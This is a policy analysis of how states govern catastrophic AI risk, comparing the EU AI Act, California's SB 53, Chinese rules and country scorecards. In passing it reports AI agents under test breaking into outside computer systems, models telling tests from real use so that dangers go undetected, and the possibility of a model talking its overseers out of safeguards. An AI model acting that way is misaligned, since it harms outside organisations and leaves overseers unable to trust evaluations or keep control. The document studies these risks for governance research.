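# Which features of a state's AI governance lower catastrophic risk

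## What does it mean for a state to govern catastrophic AI risk well?

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, governments declared that the most capable AI systems pose particular safety risks, including misuse and loss of human control. Since then, some governments have written legal duties for the companies that build these systems. Others rely on the companies' voluntary commitments, or on state institutes that test models but cannot block them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the summit, found that most risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are beginning to turn parts of it into law.

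A state governs catastrophic AI risk well if its rules, institutions and conduct make a catastrophe less likely. That likelihood is hard to judge because no AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can compare states by how many they have had.

### Frontier AI and the routes to catastrophe

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, from writing software to answering biology questions, because its developer trains it on very large and varied data. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units affect one another. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights and enough computer chips can run the model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, which keeps the number of frontier developers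 (the organizations that train frontier AI) small.

A law needs a more precise definition than "near the highest", and proposals differ on what it should be. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early case for public rules on such models, defined them by dangerous capabilities sufficient to cause severe harm. The paper acknowledged that a regulator would then have to judge whether a model is dangerous before knowing whether the rules cover it. The main alternative is a threshold in training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Officials can check compute more easily, but a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. The World Internet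 Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sets no compute threshold and lets the definition change with the technology, which is workable in a research report but much less so in a statute.

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass death, vast economic damage or a lasting loss of human control. Biased hiring algorithms, leaks of personal data and deepfakes can seriously harm their victims, but they fall outside this definition. A state can strictly regulate these harms, and what chatbots may say, without lowering catastrophic risk, so anyone comparing states has to sort their rules by the harm they target before counting them.

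One route to catastrophe is misuse, in which a person or group uses a capable model to do harm they could not have managed alone. The usual examples are a biological weapon and a large cyberattack. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models would give such help, and it remains hard to tell how much material obstacles, such as obtaining the right supplies, still hold novices back.

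Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This would require a system with goals its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue them against resistance, and enough access and permissions to do damage. Unintended goals arise easily in small experiments. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but their evidence stops at December 2025, before AI agents under test broke into outside organisations' computer systems in summer 2026.

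The remaining route is the theft or spread of a dangerous model. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it, and the weights of the leading openly published models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once a copy is out, no one can recall it, and its new holders can remove the safeguards. Even a government that ordered a developer to delete a model would struggle to prove to other states that no copy survived. A stolen model causes harm through misuse or loss of control, but it deserves separate treatment because the developer can no longer monitor users, cut off access or repair a fault.

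### Two theories of governing well

In *What Is Governance?*, Fukuyama (2013) defined governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not that government is democratic. He considered four ways to measure its quality. Procedures include whether a state hires officials on merit and gives each office defined responsibilities. Capacity covers resources and the professional skill of staff. Autonomy is how much freedom politicians give an agency to decide how to do its job. Results are what citizens get, such as literacy, health or safe streets.

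Fukuyama thought procedures were an insufficient measure of governance, since a bureaucracy can recruit impeccably and still be poor at getting things done. He rejected results outright as a measure, because they depend on much besides the state. His example is the Coleman Report of the 1960s, which found that the friends and families of American pupils mattered far more to their education than public spending did. His most useful claim is that the two remaining measures, capacity and autonomy, interact. An agency with no autonomy is burdened with detailed instructions, while one with complete autonomy chooses its own goals, as the military services of Imperial Germany and Japan came to do. The best level of autonomy lies between these extremes and rises with capacity. On this view, an office full of incompetent political appointees should be bound by clear rules, and highly trained professionals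 should have more discretion.

If that is right, a long and detailed AI statute is not in itself a sign of quality. A regulator whose staff can judge a developer's technical claims may do better with a broad mandate that lets them adapt as the technology changes, while one without such staff is probably safer with a checklist, even though the checklist will become outdated. Fukuyama also distrusted scores for whole countries because competence varies widely between agencies of the same state. He pointed to work that measured capacity separately in more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies. A state's general reputation for sound administration is therefore weak evidence of competence in the office, often a new one, that deals with frontier AI.

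Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin's *The Government of Risk* (2001) compares nine British regimes for controlling particular risks, ranging from dangerous dogs to radon gas in homes and pesticide residues in drinking water (Regulatory Frontlines, *Brief book review*, 2019). Every such regime has to gather information, set standards and change behaviour. The legal scholar Colin Scott generalises this idea in *Regulation in the Age of Governance*, where a control system holds some standard, compares what is happening with that standard, and acts to close the gap, as a thermostat does. If one part is missing, the others achieve little, as when nobody checks compliance with a legal limit or a bad test result triggers no action.

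One body rarely does all of this. Scott notes that American agencies often hold all the functions, while in most other rich democracies legislatures write the rules, a mix of departments, agencies and private bodies monitors compliance, and courts impose the penalties. Judging a state by its AI regulator alone would therefore miss much of the regime.

Seven features of a state may lower catastrophic AI risk. Most fit one of the tasks in *The Government of Risk* fairly well.

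| Criterion | What it asks of a state | Task it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Do frontier developers have legal duties that bear on catastrophic risk? | Setting standards |
| Enforcement capacity | Does the regulator have the staff, expertise, access, powers and independence to find and correct breaches? | Changing behaviour, and gathering information |
| Testing before release | Does someone competent examine a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its release? | Gathering information |
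| Laboratory security | Can developers keep thieves, including foreign states, away from model weights? | Changing behaviour |
| Transparency | Do developers and their staff tell the government about dangers and incidents? | Gathering information |
| Halt power | Could the government, in law and in practice, stop the training, use or release of a model? | Changing behaviour |
| Political will | Would leaders use these means when that is costly? | None in particular; it drives all of them |

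Laboratory security and political will do not fit neatly in the table. Security is a condition inside a company, which the state can require, check or help with. Political will belongs to the politicians who set an agency's goals. Fukuyama deliberately left goals out of his definition of governance, though he admitted that the two could not always be separated. They cannot be separated for catastrophic AI risk, because a highly capable agency whose ministers want it only to speed up the industry would be well run by his definition but would not lower the risk.

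A regime can also perform its tasks only on paper. In *Risk regulation under pressure*, Hood and Rothstein (2001) studied how British institutions reacted to demands for more openness. In the regime for convicted child sex offenders released from prison, officials adopted written checklists for assessing risk. The checklists were meant to help them allocate scarce resources, but many of the officials interviewed said they also gave staff a defence if someone they had assessed reoffended. A developer's safety framework is its published statement of which capabilities it regards as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Such a framework could easily serve both purposes too, so its existence is weak evidence that anyone is safer.

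### From a state's act to the level of risk

A state seldom acts on an AI model directly. It passes a law, funds a testing team or issues an order, which can make a catastrophe less likely by changing what developers do. Suppose a law requires developers to test, before release, whether a model can help make a biological weapon. The law lowers risk only if some developer would otherwise have skipped the test or done it badly, and only if that developer fixes or holds back a model that fails. The test must also be able to find the danger, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The danger may also arise earlier than the law assumes, if the developer uses the model internally before releasing it.

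Because each step depends on the one before, their effects multiply. As an invented example, suppose a state has jurisdiction over developers who account for half of the world's catastrophic AI risk, its law changes the conduct behind half of that risk, and the change cuts the risk from that conduct by a fifth. World risk then falls by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5 per cent. It falls by less if developers respond by moving to places with laxer rules, which *Frontier AI Regulation* raised as a way regulation could backfire. The same law would achieve almost nothing through this channel in a state that hosts no frontier developer.

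Governance therefore matters most in the few states that host frontier developers or large computing clusters. According to Barnett, relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, and a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. A government with such a data centre on its territory can physically inspect it and, if necessary, switch it off.

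The harm does not stay where the model was built, though, because a copied model can be run anywhere and an attack it helped to plan can happen anywhere. States without AI developers share the exposure but have little control over its source. They can still make misuse harder and its consequences milder, for instance by controlling the materials needed for a biological attack or strengthening critical infrastructure. States that host developers have more control, but Barnett observes that a state that unilaterally slows its own developers risks falling behind its rivals, so he concludes that lasting restraint would need international verification.

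### Prediction without outcomes

Researchers can test whether speed limits save lives by comparing road deaths in places with different limits. They cannot use this method to test whether AI governance lowers catastrophic risk, because no country has ever had an AI catastrophe and a regression needs outcomes that vary.

The absence of a catastrophe so far also does not show that the risk is small. Almost four years have passed since the launch of ChatGPT. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 50 per cent in each of those years, there would still have been a one in sixteen chance of seeing none. Ruling out a steady chance of 1 per cent a year at 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the chance is not steady because the systems keep changing. Conclusive data on catastrophic risk would have to come from a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues describe an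 "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench useless measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

So a claim that some feature of governance predicts lower risk has to rest on indirect evidence. The most readily available evidence is intermediate outcomes, meaning things observable between a rule and a catastrophe, such as whether a developer tests a model or reports an incident. Researchers can compare these across states, or before and after a law. Such comparisons can show that a state changed a developer's conduct, but not whether the new conduct lowers the risk. Developers can also learn to satisfy the measure without making the improvements it is meant to track, much as schools teach to the test.

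Incidents, meaning real failures that fall short of catastrophe, show which safeguards broke down and how. Comparing countries by their number of incidents can be misleading, because a country with many recorded incidents may simply record them more thoroughly. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements in areas such as incident reporting and sharing near misses.

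Unlike AI, hazardous industries such as aviation and nuclear power have a long history of accidents under regulators of differing quality. But the analogy is weak because a large AI model, unlike a reactor, can be copied onto a hard drive. Developers also understand these models far less well than engineers understand reactors, and the models' capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

Surveys can ask experts directly how much a given measure would lower the risk. Fukuyama criticized expert surveys in general because experts may mean different things when they answer the same question about a concept that is not well established. Surveys about AI catastrophe have the further problem that no forecast of one has ever come true, so there is no track record for telling good judges from bad.

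Formal models, such as game-theoretic models of developers racing one another, require their makers to state their assumptions, and they can show how a sensible-looking rule might make matters worse. But they cannot supply the missing numbers. For example, such a model has to assume how much safety a developer gives up to stay ahead, so its conclusion partly reflects that assumption.

None of these is good evidence on its own, but they can mislead for different reasons. A developer that games its test reports has no influence on the accident record of airlines, and a bad analogy with airlines does not distort a count of AI incidents. Agreement between them is therefore much stronger evidence than another study of the same kind, and a feature that only one of them supports deserves less confidence.

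## Which rules address catastrophe, and which address present-day harms or content?

Some strict AI rules do little about catastrophic risk. For example, since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a government security assessment before offering the public a chatbot able to sway opinion. The European Union can fine a company up to 7 per cent of its turnover for scraping faces from the internet to build a facial recognition database.

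A law's stated purpose seldom shows whether it addresses catastrophe, present-day harms or content. Article 1 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, lists the Act's aims as improving the internal market, promoting trustworthy AI, and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the environment. Almost any AI rule would fit those aims, so each provision has to be classified separately, mainly by asking four questions.

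1. Which harm does the provision name? Mass casualties, weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control point towards catastrophe. Discrimination, privacy, fraud and unwelcome speech point away from it.
2. What triggers it? A rule aimed at catastrophe usually applies because of what a model can do, or because of how much computation went into it. Rules on present-day harms tend to apply because of a use, such as hiring, and content rules because of an output, such as a fake video.
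3. Does it reach training and internal deployment, meaning the developer's own use of a model inside the company? A biased hiring tool harms nobody until someone uses it on applicants, so a rule that starts at the point of sale starts early enough. A thief can copy a dangerous model long before any sale.
4. What counts as a breach? It may be a forbidden answer, a forbidden use, or a failure to examine and control a dangerous model.

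A rule can name a catastrophic harm and still regulate content. Suppose a state bans chatbots from explaining how to make a nerve agent. The harm is mass death, but the trigger is an output and the breach is a forbidden answer. A developer could comply by training its model to refuse, but the knowledge would remain in the weights for anyone who stole them and removed the refusals. The ban offers some protection against a casual misuser but none against theft, or against a model that escapes its developer's control during a test. When a rule's named harm points to one category and its trigger and reach point to another, the trigger and reach deserve more weight because they determine which developers have to act, and when.

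A rule can address catastrophe without being legally binding. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, compared the written rules of eight jurisdictions and recorded legal force separately, because a detailed recommendation and an enforceable duty can describe the same conduct.

| Provision | Harm it names | Trigger | Reach inside the developer | Breach |
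|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU prohibited practices | Manipulation, surveillance, sexual imagery without consent | Type of use or output | Only if the developer itself uses the banned system | Offering or using the system |
| EU high-risk uses | Harm to health, safety or rights in a particular setting | Type of use | Little; the duties concern the finished system | Poor risk management, documentation or human oversight |
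| EU systemic-risk duties | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but also bias and disinformation | Capability, presumed from training compute | Yes, with doubts about unreleased models | Failing to test, mitigate, report or secure |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | Training compute, plus revenue for most duties | Yes | Missing documents or reports, misleading statements, departing from one's own framework |
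| China's generative AI measures | Harmful content, discrimination, unfair dealing | A public service that can sway opinion | None | Launching without assessment, or unlawful output |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Weapons proliferation and loss of control, among others | Scenario, scale and level of intelligence | Advice only | None |

### The EU's AI Act

The bans in Article 5 are probably the best-known part of the Act. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes their targets as manipulation, exploitation, social control and surveillance that inherently violate fundamental rights. One example from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is voice-activated toys that encourage children to do dangerous things. The bans depend on a system's purpose, regardless of how capable the underlying model is. An employer may not use software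 to read the emotions of staff, for example, but a shop may run the same software on customers if it tells them.

In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, added a ban to the list. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), it covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and it applies from December. The Omnibus also postponed much of the regime for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Someone tracking the general strictness of EU law would have to record both a tightening and a relaxation that month, though neither concerns catastrophic risk.

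According to Prabhakar and colleagues, a provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, govern its data, document it, provide for human oversight and monitor it after sale. A few entries on the high-risk list bear on large accidents, such as AI used as a safety component in electricity or water supply. But even there, the duties depend on where the system is installed. A model that could help design a pathogen does not become high-risk because of that ability if nobody uses it for hiring, lending or running a power grid.

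The Act considers capability only in its chapter on general-purpose models, which places extra duties on providers of models "with systemic risk". *Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the provision, includes the definition. A systemic risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale along the value chain, the businesses that build on a model. It also has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

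The EU AI Act defines systemic risk by scale more than by catastrophe. The definition deliberately covers fundamental rights as well as public security. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage of the Act, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control and models that copy themselves in the same sentence as bias, disinformation and privacy. A provider that spent its whole evaluation budget on testing for discriminatory output would be working on a systemic risk in the recital's sense.

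The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show compliance, shifts the focus of the duties back towards catastrophe. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks: the weapons already named, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. They are also expected to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Three of the four fixed risks clearly pass the sorting test. Manipulation is a borderline case, since it could cover anything from a model talking its overseers out of a safeguard to ordinary political persuasion.

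The compute trigger may come to cover far more models than intended. In the statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. If it does neither, duties meant for a few dangerous models will apply to large models in general, and the regulator's attention will be spread across all of them.

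It is also somewhat unclear how far the duties apply inside a developer. Under a recital in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, ordinary models that a company uses purely for internal processes are exempt, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the obligations. Signatories of the Code accept duties throughout a model's life, including development before release. Yet the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a developer that ran an unreleased model as a research assistant could argue that the Act did not yet apply. This matters because the break-ins of summer 2026 involved agents that their developers were still testing.

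### California's SB 53

California's definition is much more exact. The law took effect in January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

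- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Fifty serious injuries is a low threshold for a catastrophe. An earlier draft set it at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar minimum of dozens of casualties or billions of dollars, and describes it as consistent with both SB 53 and the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters. The low threshold does little harm here because the other conditions separate catastrophes from other harms. Ten thousand separate AI-assisted frauds could cost more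 than $1 billion in total and still fall outside the definition, because no single incident reached that figure. A fall in share prices does not count as damage either.

Some exclusions leave out risks that could be catastrophic. The cyberattack clause covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight, so a criminal gang that directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network seems to fall outside it. The EU recital has no such limit. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, which presumably includes lawful military use, and information a model provides if that information is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Because the definition counts only casualties and dollar damage, a lasting loss of control that had so far killed nobody and destroyed nothing would not meet it, though many people would already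 call that a catastrophe.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must have a procedure for managing catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of that risk, every three months by default. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, has nearly identical text, according to Zhang and colleagues.

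SB 53 looks weaker on the last of the four questions. It rightly targets catastrophic risk, but it leaves each developer to decide how strict its safeguards should be. A large developer breaches the law by failing to publish or send a required document, misleading the public, not reporting an incident, or departing from its own framework. The law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a developer that faithfully followed a lax framework would be in compliance.

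### China

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so a document on "AI *anquan*" may concern censorship, data protection, hacking or loss of control, and readers have to check its contents to find out which. English versions of the same text can differ for this reason. Zhang and colleagues call a 2024 document *Basic Security Requirements*, while the American translation they cite uses *Basic Safety Requirements*.

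China's main binding instrument is the Interim Measures for generative AI services of August 2023, from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise society must file their models with the authorities and pass a security assessment before launch. To pass, they must show that a model upholds core socialist values, does not discriminate, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects individual rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable. A national standard of April 2025 translates these requirements into 31 risk categories with test criteria. The scheme applies only to services offered to the public, so a company would not have to file a far more capable model that it kept for its own engineers.

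Later Chinese rules take the same approach. Measures in force since September 2025 regulate outputs by requiring labels on synthetic text, images, audio and video, some visible to users and some hidden in the file's metadata. The 2026 rules on human-like services cover chatbots that imitate a person and address concerns such as users' emotional dependence on them. These protections may be sensible, but they would not cover a system that could plan a cyberattack but did not imitate a person.

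Some Chinese documents do address catastrophic risk. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not legally binding, covers the proliferation of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons and the loss of human control. A national standards committee and the country's computer emergency team updated it to version 2.0 in September 2025 and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and guidelines from September 2025 sort incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues, who want China to go further, still judge that its existing measures "primarily target content-level and security-related harms rather than catastrophic risk prevention".

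China's binding rules for developers mostly concern content, and most of its texts on catastrophe do not bind developers. An October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, which is a statute, is a partial exception because it added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks, though that language is general. Outside government, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a voluntary framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable capabilities in hacking, biology and loss of control.

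### Two governments that drew the line themselves

On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute was to focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release, says that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

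People disagreed about how much the renaming had changed the institute's work. Kyle insisted that the work would stay the same. Ten days later, in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name reflected priorities the staff had always had, and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. A spokesperson told UKTN (2025), a technology news site, that bias and free speech had never been priorities. But eWeek pointed out that in November 2023 the institute's stated goal had been to explore all the risks, including social harms. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told The Independent (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*) that a whole range of harms might now go unaddressed.

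The government's new division separates crime and national security from fairness and speech, rather than catastrophe from everything else. The institute's list includes fraud and child sexual abuse images, and the institute has gained a criminal misuse team that studies such harms with the Home Office. These harms are grave, but they happen case by case, and no number of them adds up to a loss of human control. The institute still covers loss of control, now alongside crime, since Kyle's statement to Parliament mentions risks that come from the models themselves.

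In July 2025, US President Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which regulates AI content through federal purchasing. It directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and to write those requirements into their contracts. The harm it addresses is ideological bias. It applies when a model is sold to the government, not to training or internal use as such, and a breach is a failure to meet contract terms about the model's answers. An agency could fully comply with the order while buying a model that no one had tested for dangerous capabilities.

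### Does the machinery transfer?

Content rules can still matter for catastrophic risk if the state can reuse the institutions behind them. Zhang and colleagues make this case for China. Before launch, a Chinese provider has to keep documents on its training data, annotation and monitoring plans, and its model has to pass the assessment against the 31 categories. The regulator could add a safety framework to the required documents and dangerous-capability tests, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory's suite, to the assessment. The state would not need to create a new agency or a new power to keep products off the market, which takes other governments years.

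A small episode in early 2026 supports them. An open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The computer emergency team warned that it might misread instructions and delete emails or core production data, and central regulators moved fast to restrict it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. Officials who had spent years on data and network security could evidently respond to an agent acting outside its user's intentions. But the stakes were modest, and restricting state bodies is easier than stopping a company's flagship model.

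Content testers and capability testers look for different things. A content tester asks a model forbidden questions and passes it if it refuses. A capability tester needs to know what the model could do if the refusals were removed, which takes long multi-step tasks and studies of how much the model helps real people. A model that passes content tests may therefore still have dangerous capabilities. Experience with a question bank helps somewhat in learning capability testing, but probably less than one might expect given that both are called testing. A filing system that begins at public launch also comes too late to address theft or an accident inside the company before launch.

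Rules on different harms may also compete for people and money. In 2025 the chairs of the EU Code described the staff of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, as excellent but too few, and so pressed by urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of watching the frontier. They wanted 100 people in its safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. Their model for recruiting talent was the British institute, which enforces no regulation. They credited higher pay, headhunting and quick hiring, any of which a broad regulator could copy, so the example doesn't clearly support a separate body with a narrow remit. It is plausible that content or consumer work in particular uses up the budget, but confirming it would take accounts that split spending by the harm it addresses.

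Combining the aims in one instrument also carries a political risk. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 covered AI safety and security along with civil rights, procurement and government use. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. He might have revoked the safety provisions anyway, but combining them with civil rights provisions cannot have helped them survive under a president who opposed "woke" technology.

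The best evidence on whether assessment of present-day harms or content extends to catastrophic risk by itself comes from China. In February 2024, when the filing system was already running, the standards committee circulated a draft that told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including self-replication, malware and biological or chemical weapons. More than two years later, Zhang and colleagues were still proposing that the assessment include tests for such risks. Mandatory assessment had not visibly led to voluntary work on frontier risks either. They cite a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Publication is an imperfect measure, since DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking and kept the results private. Western companies do not have a strong record either, as eight of the twenty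 Chinese and Western signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments had not published the safety frameworks they promised.

Existing regulatory machinery seems to make catastrophe rules easier to adopt without making a government more likely to adopt them. In the meantime, it can make a state's governance of catastrophic risk look stronger than it is. Even Zhang and colleagues, who understand the difference between this machinery and catastrophe rules, write that China's 2023 measures establish government oversight of frontier AI development and mandate evaluations before deployment. Both statements are true but incomplete, and a reader who didn't ask what the evaluations were for would wrongly conclude that China had been checking its most powerful models for catastrophic dangers since 2023.

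## What do existing country scorecards measure?

Country scorecards compare states' AI governance using a list of indicators. Existing scorecards mostly group catastrophe with other harms, and their makers work largely from published documents. A high score therefore shows that a country has written and announced a lot about AI, which is only loosely connected with the chance of a catastrophe. So readers can't reliably learn which features lower catastrophic risk by looking at what the top-scoring states have in common.

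The 24-country assessment in the World Internet Conference's November 2026 report is the scorecard closest to this report's question. Thirteen of the countries are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income and three are poorer. For each country, the assessors used public sources to answer 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. The answers determine the country's tier, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D, on each of 22 indicators in six dimensions. The assessors published the rule for every tier but chose not to combine the tiers into country scores or a ranking.

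They treat Tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". The table shows how often countries reached them. For example, the 51 per cent in the top row means that about half of 96 assessments (24 countries on four indicators) ended in S or A.

| Dimension | Assessments in Tier S or A | Most widespread indicator | Least widespread indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organization | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 of 24 countries) | Resources and oversight inside government (7) |
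| Monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Identifying risk signals (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reports (10) | Incident and near-miss reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research and risk modelling (11) | Deployment controls (5) |
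| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about a third) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

The 24 countries do best at things a ministry can do without confronting a company, such as adopting standards and joining international bodies. Only five have stable deployment controls, which cover approving systems before use, requiring safeguards, and suspending or withdrawing systems that cause trouble.

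The assessors linked five indicators to catastrophic and existential risks, by which they mainly mean loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities:

- safety research and risk modelling, where 11 countries reach S or A;
- adversarial testing and safety audits, where fewer than 40 per cent do;
- deployment controls, where five do;
- independent verification, where slightly more than 40 per cent do;
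- cross-border warnings and joint exercises, where seven do.

All five indicators except safety research also appear on the report's lists for misuse or for failures of critical systems. They measure general abilities that might help with a catastrophe but that a country can often show on other problems. For instance, a country could reach Tier A on deployment controls by requiring approval for high-risk medical AI, having a procedure for suspending products, and using it once against a chatbot that leaked personal data.

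The 130 questions also leave out several of the seven criteria. None covers whether developers protect model weights from theft, whether the government could stop a training run, or whether the law protects employees who report dangers. One indicator includes "willingness to govern", but the assessors measure it by things such as a dedicated budget, rules for the government's own use of AI, and training for civil servants. A government could have all of these and still give in when a large developer objects.

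### How a country earns Tier A

The indicator for laws, policies and ethical rules sounds closest to measuring binding rules on frontier developers. To reach Tier A, a country needs at least one of six kinds of rule and at least one of two kinds of regulatory action. A law on AI-generated or synthetic content meets the first requirement. Opening an investigation into a specific AI product, or holding a regulatory meeting about one, meets the second. Decisions by privacy, consumer and competition authorities also count as regulatory action.

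A country would be in Tier A if it passed a law requiring labels on deepfakes and its privacy regulator then investigated how a chatbot company stores conversations. It would not need any rules on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and a developer there could train and release a dangerous model without breaking any law.

Now suppose a neighbouring country requires frontier developers to test whether their models can help make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that can. Developers comply, so the regulator has not had to investigate anyone. If this is the country's only AI measure, it is placed in Tier B, even though its law probably does more to prevent a catastrophe. To reach Tier S, it would also need a law on synthetic content, which is one of the six conditions. The condition on obligations for advanced models can be met by any mandatory duties on "general-purpose,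 generative or frontier" models, including duties about what chatbots may say.

The assessors did not make a mistake by their own standards, since they set out to cover five areas of risk, including information integrity and the social effects of AI. The mistake would be a reader's, in taking the tier as a measure of protection against catastrophe. An indicator for that purpose could keep the yes-or-no format and record different facts:

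1. Does a rule in force oblige developers to find out whether a model can give expert help with mass-casualty weapons, carry out a large cyberattack or evade human control?
2. Does the duty start during training and cover internal deployment?
3. Must the developer fix or withhold a model when the findings are bad?
4. Has an authority checked any of these findings itself, and has a developer changed a model or delayed a release as a result?

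The deepfake country would get four noes, while California and the EU would each get at least one yes. The last question is the hardest to answer from public documents, and probably the most informative.

### An index with an existential-safety pillar

*Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores 40 countries on six pillars, including a separate one for catastrophe called existential safety preemption. The United States came first with 76.0 out of 100, followed by the United Kingdom with 74.6, China with 72.7 and South Korea with 70.3. Peru came last with 15.8.

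Government strategy on existential risk makes up 60 per cent of the score for the existential-safety pillar. All 40 countries scored zero on this part because Zeng and colleagues found no such strategy in any of them. The other 40 per cent comes from the grades that the Future of Life Institute gave AI companies in 2024 for their existential-safety strategies. Only three countries had a graded company. Anthropic got a D+, Google DeepMind (counted as British) got a D, OpenAI got a D-, and xAI, Meta and China's Zhipu AI each got an F.

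The finding about governments is useful, but the company part credits a state for company conduct that its government may not have influenced. A country without a graded company cannot earn those points, whatever its government does. Using more recent grades would barely separate the countries. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, the best existential-safety grade among nine companies was still D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI, and six companies got an F.

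A nearly empty pillar also does little to lower a country's total. If the six pillars count equally, a country that scores zero on existential safety can still score 83 out of 100. Averaging lets high scores on other pillars hide a gap in the subject that matters most here.

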